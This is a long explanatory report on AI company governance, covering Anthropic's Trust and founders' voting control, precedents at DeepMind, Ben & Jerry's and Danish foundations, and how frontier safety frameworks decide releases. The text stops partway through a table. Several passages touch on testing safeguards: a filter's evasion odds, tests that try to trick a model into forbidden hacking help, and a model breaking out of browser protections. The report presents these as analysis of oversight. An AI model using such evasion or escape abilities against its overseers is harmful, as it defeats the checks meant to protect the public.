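Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and another company official decided whether a model met the requirements, then sent their decision and the supporting reports to the board and the Trust before release. The board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy but didn't need its consent. Version 3.2, adopted in 2026, gave the Trust a power over external reviewers. That matters because trustees who rely entirely on executives for information will find it hard to tell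 when the executives are wrong. A critical review could give the trustees grounds to question or replace directors, though it would not stop a release by itself.

There is no public sign that the Trust has ever opposed Anthropic's management. The trustees did not publicly object when Anthropic gave up the RSP's old pause commitment in February 2026, or when the founders sought control of most stockholder votes later that year. They may have agreed with both decisions or won changes in private. The Trust doesn't have to make public filings, so outsiders would probably not know. At OpenAI, the chair of the safety committee has testified under oath to two formal requests for delay. Nobody has given comparable evidence about Anthropic's Trust, so there is no known decision that Anthropic's executives would have made differently without it.

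### The founders' controlling share

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its share-sale filing to regulators on June 1. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing stock with extra votes for Amodei and other co-founders, to help protect them from pressure by outside stockholders. They had never had such stock. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026), so ordinary shares would have given him little say in a stockholder vote.

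By September, Anthropic was asking its stockholders to approve voting control for its seven co-founders, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. The arrangement is now in force through the founders' Class F share, which carries just over half of the general votes. Amodei can't vote the share alone, because a majority of the founders must agree on how to vote it. If they can't agree, its votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders.

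The Trust keeps its four seats, but the new share changed who elects the other three directors. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two, and investors with voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi. Now the founders can elect all three even if every other stockholder votes against them, so investors no longer have a guaranteed seat.

The founders also gained a strong position in any general vote on the Trust's future. All the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes, so outside investors could not reach even a simple majority without the founders. If the old 85% threshold applied to such a vote today, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, and their own Class A shares would supply part of that.

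Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. This fits with another new class of stock, Class E, which Anthropic issues to employees other than the co-founders. Class E stock has no financial value and carries votes only on certain limited matters. If changing the Trust is one of them, employees have a say that most investors lack. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign in 2023 to reverse their board's decision, whereas Anthropic's employees might be able to side with their chief executive by voting.

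The designers justified the override as protection for stockholders against bad trustees. On Mowshowitz's reading, it now gives the most power to the founders, two of whom, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are the company's chief executive and president. This could protect Anthropic's mission from investors who want faster releases, but it makes the Trust a weaker check on the founders, because they can help take away its powers if they persuade enough employees.

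### What changed with the listing

When Anthropic completed its share sale on November 20, 2026, some of its largest investors were left with no votes on general matters. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% before the sale of some extra shares. Both companies hold Class N stock, which has the same financial rights as Class A, but neither can use those shares to elect a director or help vote down the Trust. Stein-Perlman's original worry about the two companies is therefore much less likely to come true through a stockholder vote.

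They can still put pressure on Anthropic in other ways. Google, for example, has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. A long delay to a profitable model would make those bills harder to pay, whatever the Trust's directors thought about the model's safety. Zinner cautions that having contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

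For now, the money from the listing should make a delay easier to afford. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months from the end of September. It would be hard to argue that holding back a model for two months would make the company run out of cash. Directors who wanted to do so would still have to face employees and stockholders watching the share price.

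Nasdaq also treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the founders hold more than half the votes. Such companies can skip some of the exchange's rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. If Anthropic used that exemption, outsiders would have to rely more on the Trust to choose directors who will question the executives.

The balance would shift again if enough founders left for their controlling share to lapse. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point. But Class A stockholders would then elect the other three directors and control general votes, so investors could try to weaken the Trust without the founders' permission.

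## How did similar safeguards fare in other companies?

The current arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic are too new to have much of a record, but owners have come into conflict with protected missions at other companies. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 after promising it an ethics board. Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and left its social mission to an independent board. In Denmark, foundations have controlled large companies for generations.

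### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of selling to Google. Google never announced who sat on it. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that the companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. Under the agreement, a panel called the Ethics Board would control any AGI that DeepMind built. One source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

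Control of AGI itself would be a much larger power than OpenAI's safety committee has over individual releases. But the panel would gain that control only once AGI existed, and outsiders couldn't tell who would decide whether it did, because neither company published the agreement. Google and the founders could presumably have sued each other over a breach, though the founders worked for Google, which owned all of DeepMind and could choose its directors. No charity regulator or outside stockholder had a claim.

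DeepMind's founders evidently wanted more protection, because they spent years negotiating for it. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had sought a separate legal structure, possibly one that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. They told employees about the plan in 2017. Google ended the talks in 2021, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told employees in April. A board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

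Google had a reasonable objection to making DeepMind independent, since it would have kept paying for a laboratory it no longer controlled. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debt that year. The founders could have resigned, but they would have had to leave the computers and research behind. There is no public evidence that the Ethics Board ever changed a decision.

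### What Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's got its protections in detailed contracts, most of which became public through lawsuits. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) sets out the terms. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and "Class I" directors, who chose their own successors, held the other nine. Only a majority of the Class I directors could ask for one of them to be removed. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and it could stop the chief executive from using the trademark in ways the board reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations. It also appointed the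 chief executive, after consulting the board in good faith, and controlled the staff through the chief executive.

For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever agreed to keep the factory open, according to the directors' complaint against Unilever. If this account is right, the contract prevented a closure that the executives wanted.

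### The break over sales in Israel

In July 2020 the board of Ben & Jerry's told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. A year later the company announced that it would not renew the license of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee who controlled the website, added a sentence saying that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors, who had authority over the brand's mission, had not approved the sentence and publicly disowned it.

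At least six US states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him the rights to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued in July to protect its authority over the brand, but the transfer had already closed. The merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's would be entitled to an injunction. A federal judge nevertheless refused one that August, finding that the company had not shown irreparable harm. The wording of the agreement may also have weakened the board's case, because it covered actions by the chief executive and Unilever had made this transfer itself.

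Unilever's stockholders sued too, alleging that it had hidden the board's 2020 resolution from them. Judge Lorna Schofield ruled that Unilever did not have to disclose the resolution because the company had kept operational control over whether to carry it out, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*.

The board and Unilever settled in December 2022. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, but it could reject a choice on reasonable grounds. It rejected her first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. The board sued again that November, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement and had blocked its statements about Gaza.

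### How the independent directors lost their seats

Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum couldn't dismiss Ben & Jerry's Class I directors, so it changed who was eligible to serve. A new nine-year term limit, which counted years already served, disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining Class I directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the board's eight members had left by late January 2026, and that the two who remained were linked to the parent companies.

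On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He wrote that the board's powers were listed "exhaustively" and did not include suing on behalf of Ben & Jerry's (Inklebarger, 2026, in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). Ben & Jerry's itself may have had enforceable rights, but Magnum appoints the people who run it. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf for the missed settlement payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), a Reuters report.

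| Protection | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Class I directors choose their successors | Lasted 25 years, until the owner changed the eligibility rules; the directors can challenge the change |
| Board can block harmful uses of the trademark | Did not stop the 2022 transfer |
| Board leads on the social mission | Worked in private for two decades, then failed once the owner strongly disagreed |
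| Owner consults the board on the chief executive | Disputed; the board says Unilever ousted one in 2025 for supporting its activism, and Unilever says he resigned |
| Company keeps giving to charity | Guaranteed for ten years; the money for its foundation stopped in 2025 |
| Settlement payments | Claims worth $4.5 million are going ahead |

The rights that have held up best in court involve specific sums of money. A judge can easily tell whether Unilever paid $2.5 million, but deciding whether a statement about Gaza fits a "progressive, nonpartisan" mission is much harder. Fried and Reiter think it doesn't fit, because the historical mission centered on sustainability, charity and food ingredients. If they are right, the directors also stretched the rules.

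Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace its charitable foundation. Ben Cohen, a co-founder of the company, called the appointments improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The foundation says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding. Magnum calls this a "mischaracterization" (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). Magnum also reports that the brand's sales grew about 9% this year, so customers do not seem to have punished it for losing the old board.

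### Can mission guardians do too much?

Most critics of these arrangements expect the people who guard a company's mission to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter warn that these guardians may also go too far. Guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and nobody can pay them for results because a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to measure. They may therefore harm both investors and their own cause, a problem that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble" and find at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the West Bank, but Zinger can now sell there permanently. At OpenAI, Altman returned, most of the directors who had dismissed him left, and several leading safety researchers later departed.

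Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is less exposed because its stockholders can override the Trust, a power they call a "kill switch". They accept that the switch should stop trustees from going too far but also makes them more likely to do too little. They doubt investors would use it when humanity was really in danger, partly because the public would condemn them. That is less reassuring when people disagree about the danger, which is also when the Trust would be most useful. Investors who think a model is safe would see a trustee who wants to hold it back as unreasonable.

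The paper dates from May 2026, before Anthropic's founders gained their controlling share. The trustees now probably have more reason to worry about offending the founders than about offending investors.

Fried told Fortune in June that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreements if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price (Gioino, 2026, in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). He considered Anthropic's design better but untested.

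The evidence for "double trouble" is weaker than the phrase suggests. Zinger was already selling in the West Bank before the board acted, and he did not get the English trademarks, so the directors changed part of what they objected to. Fried and Reiter put the fall in Unilever's market value at almost $10 billion, and Gioino puts it at $20 billion to $26 billion over a longer period. But Unilever also published disappointing results in July 2021 and later failed in a bid for part of the drug company GSK, so it's hard to say how much of the loss the board caused.

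*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article that predates the paper, argues the opposite, that a subsidiary with a social mission is fatally vulnerable to an unchecked parent company and that the law should impose duties on the parent to protect it. The events of 2025 and 2026 fit this account well. Unilever and Magnum could appoint the chief executive, cut off funding and rewrite the bylaws, while the directors could do little except object. Fried and Reiter answer that the directors still did great damage for four years before the owner pushed them out. Both can be true, since the directors could start an expensive fight without having the power to win it.

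Fried and Reiter separately argue that if only one or two AI companies have guardians, others will take up the profitable projects those companies abandon, so the public will gain little.

### Companies that foundations own

Foundation-owned companies have a much better record. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes. In 2004 Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, and Caspar Rose compared firms listed in Copenhagen and found that those controlled by foundations performed no worse than the others. In a 2018 study of Danish companies, Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned firms replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. According to a widely quoted figure from this Danish research, they have about a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years, compared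 with about 10% for other companies.

These studies compare companies that already differed in other ways, so they can't show that foundation ownership caused the different outcomes. Founders usually give a foundation a business that is already successful, and a company with little debt is likely to last longer whoever owns it. A company can also survive without keeping to its mission. In *Response* (2025), Eldar and Ørberg question how much scores for environmental and social performance can reveal about nonprofit control.

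Fried and Reiter explain why foundation control may not transfer to AI companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists to give the company a stable base and to pay for research and charity, and it needs the company's profits to do so. The charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey likewise needs dividends to run a school. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, may require its directors to give up profits. A foundation's century-long record of protecting a company's profits is therefore not evidence that it would uphold a safety rule that reduced them.

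In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chairman and six other independent directors announced that they would leave because they could not agree with the foundation on the makeup of the board. The company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and the foundation wanted faster change. The foundation had effective control, but used it to improve the business.

Another difference is that foundation-owned firms have mostly been able to grow from their own profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside investors. A company can sell shares without ending its foundation's control if the foundation keeps most of the votes, as Novo Nordisk's does. But each time a company needs more money, investors can ask for different rules, and they have more reason to ask if they expect the mission to cost them money.

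### What the lasting arrangements had

The foundations at Novo Nordisk and Hershey can replace the directors who run the business. Ben & Jerry's board had authority over certain subjects, but the chief executive answered to the owner, and DeepMind's panel was set up for a technology that did not yet exist. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's whole board, so in this respect it is closer to the Danish model than Anthropic's Trust is. But OpenAI's two boards still largely overlap, and Thomsen and the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann found that Danish foundation-owned companies did better when the foundation kept more distance from their management, for example by having separate boards.

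Hershey's trust also had an outside enforcer. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell their controlling stake, and Pennsylvania's attorney general got a court order that stopped them. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost stockholders about $2.7 billion. They thought the intervention was a mistake that also hurt the school, since it kept the trust's wealth tied up in one company. But it kept the trust in control of Hershey when the trustees themselves wanted to sell. Nobody outside DeepMind or Google could have protected the Ethics Board in this way. Ben & Jerry's negotiators could have provided for enforcement with one sentence giving the independent directors the right to sue in the company's name and have the company pay their lawyers.

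## What do safety frameworks require, and who judges compliance?

An AI company's safety framework is more specific than the social mission that Ben & Jerry's directors tried to defend. But executives and their staff usually decide for themselves whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether the protections are good enough.

### The parts of a framework

METR is a research organization that evaluates AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the policies of twelve companies, including Meta and xAI, have in common. A typical framework has a capability threshold, a test for it, a required safeguard, a decision-maker, and some exceptions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how these parts work together.

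Under that framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic technical training who want to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what those people could do without the model, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

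OpenAI first runs automated tests, using a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. It decides in advance what score would suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials, can then check the result. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

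Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Stein-Perlman objects in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this wording "doesn't really say anything", since sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right standard for a model of any ability. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

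At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision. The main exception lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

### One model from test to release

Suppose a company that follows OpenAI's procedure wants to launch a model in six weeks. All the results below are invented.

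| Step | Result | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model is a small update, but it is surprisingly good at biology | Does the framework cover it? |
| Automated test | It scores 68%, and the warning level is 70% | Does a near miss count? |
| Laboratory study | 9 of 20 novices finish a task with the model's help, compared with 5 of 20 without it | Is the help "meaningful"? |
| Safeguard test | A filter blocks 97% of attempts to get dangerous answers | Is 97% enough? |
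| Recommendation | The advisory group asks for two more months of work | Would more work reduce the risk enough to justify the delay? |
| Final decision | The chief executive launches on time and adds monitoring of users' accounts | Is the remaining risk acceptable? |
| Board review | The safety committee asks to see the reports | Should it step in? |

The advisory group decides unclear questions about scope. After the near miss on the automated test, it could conclude that the model is below the High threshold and recommend nothing further, in which case the company would never run the laboratory study.

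If the group does ask for the study, either side could use the result. Almost twice as many novices succeeded with the model as without it, but a gap of four people could easily be due to chance in such a small trial. An executive who wants to launch could call the evidence inconclusive, while a cautious one could say that a company should not wait for certainty about biological weapons.

Someone also has to judge whether the filter's score is good enough. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of getting through, a user who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The filter might still be good enough if the company spots and bans such users quickly. OpenAI's framework lets the company choose both how to measure a safeguard and what score the safeguard has to reach.

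The advisory group also cannot delay the launch. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster" and that leadership can decide without it. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so an executive who disliked a recommendation could choose different advisers the next year.

The board may reverse the chief executive's decision, but the framework doesn't require a board vote before launch. OpenAI wrote this version before its 2025 restructuring, and Not For Private Gain points out that it doesn't mention the safety committee's current powers. In practice, the committee can overrule the chief executive's decision.

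It is harder to dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold when the model is very capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company classified its Astra model. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also had experts try Astra against well-protected software, and the model found unknown flaws and broke out of a web browser's protections. OpenAI then declared Astra the first model to reach its Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

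OpenAI's conclusion about the safeguards is harder for outsiders to check. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring and restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and judged that the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize[d]" the risk. That judgment may well have been right, but the framework sets no refusal rate or other figure that would have obliged OpenAI to wait.

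### Who decides at each company

The table compares the most detailed frameworks.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | An internal governance body |
| Board's role | Must approve only if a comparison with other developers' risks is important to the decision; the Trust must then approve too | Approval not required, but can reverse a decision | The stated requirement is the internal body's approval |
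| Internal use | Must report on models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones | Safeguards for all Critical models and some High ones | Covers large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities |
| A firm promise | "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons | "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards | No broad release until the internal body approves the safety case |
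| An aim | "strive to advance" recommendations for the whole industry | "expect to" update the framework before any model becomes Critical | "aims to address severe risks" |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main decision document is a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months and which covers all its public models and some internal ones. A significantly more capable public model needs its own published risk analysis, but not a new Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then tell the board and the Trust what they decided. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of the policy as current on December 2, 2026.

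These two officials also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve after consulting the Trust. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "judgment calls" about what the policy means. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewer will check only whether the company followed its procedures, so a badly reasoned Risk Report could pass if the right people received it on time.

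"Marginal risk analysis" is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust get a vote. The Trust has no vote over ordinary releases. But the chief executive and the officer approve the analysis, so they can avoid the vote by concluding that the model is safe enough on its own. That would be risky if the evidence were weak, because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report.

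Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". In April the company added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind can't release a model broadly until an internal body has approved a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports on the stricter security requirements. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes both changes but calls the new governance section "thin", because the framework still depends on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

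The companies also have different rules for using models internally before release. In a statement that AI for Less Suffering quotes, Google DeepMind extends its approach to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced machine-learning research abilities. OpenAI requires safeguards against a model's unauthorized actions before it uses a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale. Anthropic's rules mostly require disclosure. It must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, but it can use the model in the meantime.

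Meta and xAI also assess their own models. The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework calls for the company to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if safeguards could not reduce the risk. xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework instead set a numerical limit, allowing a release if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. Executives have less room to dispute a numerical limit, but a company that writes its own questions can still make the test easy or hard.

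OpenAI's framework will probably change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. In May 2026 it published a separate document covering its legal obligations.

### Duties and aims

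The verbs in a framework show which statements a company could clearly violate. Anthropic says it "will maintain or improve on" its current protections against biological and chemical weapons. That is a duty, though not necessarily a legal one, and the company would violate it by removing its filters and putting nothing in their place.

Anthropic also recommends stronger protections for the whole industry, but it "cannot commit to following" them on its own. They say a developer "should" make a strong argument that its models won't enable a catastrophe. The public goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are "not hard commitments" either. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a plan to get better at finding ways around the company's own filters than all the outsiders who had earned rewards for doing so. Anthropic set a target date of January 1, 2027, had only "moderate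 confidence" of meeting it, and reported finishing in October 2026. A public goal can therefore affect how a company spends its time, especially if missing it would be embarrassing, but missing this date would not have obliged Anthropic to delay a model.

Some commitments that use the word "will" still leave the company a choice. Anthropic promises that it will keep to the protections it describes in a Risk Report or record and report noteworthy deviations. It can therefore keep its promise by disclosing a deviation, although it also says it should try to avoid lasting changes that significantly increase risk. OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" its framework at least once a year, so it could comply by reviewing the framework without changing it.

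OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) shows how a rule can start out as an aim. OpenAI wrote that companies "should" have to produce structured safety documents before continuing their most advanced training runs. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. Until it finishes that framework, OpenAI could continue a training run without a safety case and not contradict what it wrote.

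### Clauses about competitors

A company may be unwilling to adopt a costly safeguard unless its rivals do too, so several frameworks include a competitor clause. Anthropic's clause has changed substantially since 2023.

The first RSP allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the policy's example, in which a "clearly bad actor" was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe through recklessness and AI could help with the defense. A rival skipping a few tests to launch sooner would not have qualified.

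The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader footnote. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. A competitor with a similar model and a weaker filter might have been enough, even if it was not malicious and no disaster was close. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

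OpenAI's 2025 clause applies if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and can then lower its own safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share evidence that it is. Executives could not honestly use this clause based only on a rumor about a rival's launch.

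But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. If those models are already dangerous, the group might decide that weaker safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI would not clearly have to announce anything, because it would not be using the competitor clause. In terms of the first section's inequality, executives could lose less by reinterpreting the rule than by using the official exception.

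How a company defines its thresholds also affects whether a rival's release can weaken them. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's dangerous release in 2026 doesn't make OpenAI's model look less capable. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons similarly uses a baseline in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Meta's "uniquely enable" wording is more open to argument, because executives could say that a model enables nothing unique once a competitor's model can do the same.

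### Anthropic's Appendix A

The earlier clauses released a company from a promise it had already made. Under its current RSP, Anthropic starts with weaker promises and adds stronger ones in certain competitive situations, which are listed in Appendix A. The two situations that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models.

Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling of the usual rate of AI progress can also meet the threshold, if automated research is a plausible cause. For example, if more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, a doubled rate would make it 81 times more effective, because two years' progress would happen in one. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".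 The company itself decides when it has reached the threshold, and therefore when these promises begin to apply.

| Situation once Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will | Must it delay if its safeguards are too weak? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
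| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Yes, until it matches their overall reduction of risk |
| Close competitors, one of which has weak safeguards | No |
| Close competitors whose safeguards it cannot assess | No |

Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to. A third commitment is to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if Anthropic can do so at a similar or lower cost. This commitment isn't limited to highly capable models, and it doesn't necessarily require a delay.

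Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of its rivals and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If its rivals keep working at the same speed, the first promise could delay a model for about four months. After that, Anthropic could go ahead even without a strong argument for safety, unless the second promise applied. The second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless.

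The burden of proof also favors going ahead, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals. It accepts that it will often lack enough information. Under the old footnote, uncertainty about a rival was a reason to keep the existing safeguards.

### Do these clauses prevent a race or allow one?

Anthropic defends its approach as an answer to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the company that paused would lose much of its ability to study advanced models and influence the rules for them.

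An example with an invented figure shows when this argument works. Suppose a customer is five times as likely to cause a catastrophe with a careless company's model as with a careful company's. When the careful company pauses, some of its customers switch to the careless one and the rest go without. The pause makes the world more dangerous if more than a fifth of them switch, and safer if fewer do. The example leaves out other effects, such as the possibility that governments would take a pause seriously. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have led others to act.

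The argument is sound in some circumstances, but the company that wants to launch also estimates how many customers would leave. It may know little about its rivals' safeguards, and it has a financial reason to assume they are weak.

Critics can also reply that every company could use such a clause at once. For example, four careful companies might each point to a careless one, calculate that weakening their own safeguards would add only a little risk, and go ahead. Each calculation might be correct if the other three companies kept their safeguards. But if all four weaken them, the total increase in risk is roughly four times what each company expected, and a fifth careful company would have four more examples to point to.

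OpenAI's conditions limit this problem but do not remove it. Two companies with OpenAI's clause could not both invoke it in response to each other, because each would have to remain more protective than the other. Both could still invoke it in response to a third company and lower their safeguards almost to that company's level. The footnote in Anthropic's second RSP did not require Anthropic to remain more protective than the other company.

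The current RSP makes this argument harder to use. If Anthropic considers the risk from the industry's models high and relies partly on rivals' behavior to justify going ahead, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Williams and Freund had worried that under the old footnote, executives would be tempted to argue that their own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Executives could still argue this, but if the argument played a major role in the decision, they would have to convince the board and the Trust.

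Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. A company would then no longer have to judge its rivals' safeguards before deciding whether to keep its own.

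## What happened when companies rewrote their frameworks?

Executives don't have to break a safety framework if they can change it first. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also rewritten their frameworks.

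### Who can change a framework

Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its framework on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a change log. It doesn't promise advance notice, so the public may first see a change on the day it takes effect. The trustees can object to a change, but the board can adopt it without their agreement. Dario Amodei proposes changes as chief executive and can then vote on them as a director.

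The change log is most useful for small revisions. Anthropic has published redlines, which mark every altered word, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but lists none for the two big rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0. The log entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, and the second refers readers to a blog post. That post explains the company's reasons at length but doesn't mention pausing. Readers who wanted to know which promises had disappeared had to compare the two texts themselves or rely on a comparison like Williams and Freund's.

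The other companies' procedures are looser. OpenAI promises a review at least once a year. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could presumably block a change to the framework by treating it as a safety matter, but OpenAI hasn't published the terms that would show whether it can. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, Google DeepMind also reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it doubts the framework is adequate. Version 2.0 of that framework named the internal councils that could approve a response to a dangerous model, but the current version refers only to the "appropriate governance function". At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer, is responsible for updates.

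California law also requires large developers to publish significant changes, but the companies still decide what to change.

### Anthropic's eight revisions

Critics often describe the RSP's history as a steady retreat. Most of the larger revisions loosened some provisions and tightened others.

| Version | Loosened | Tightened | Clarified |
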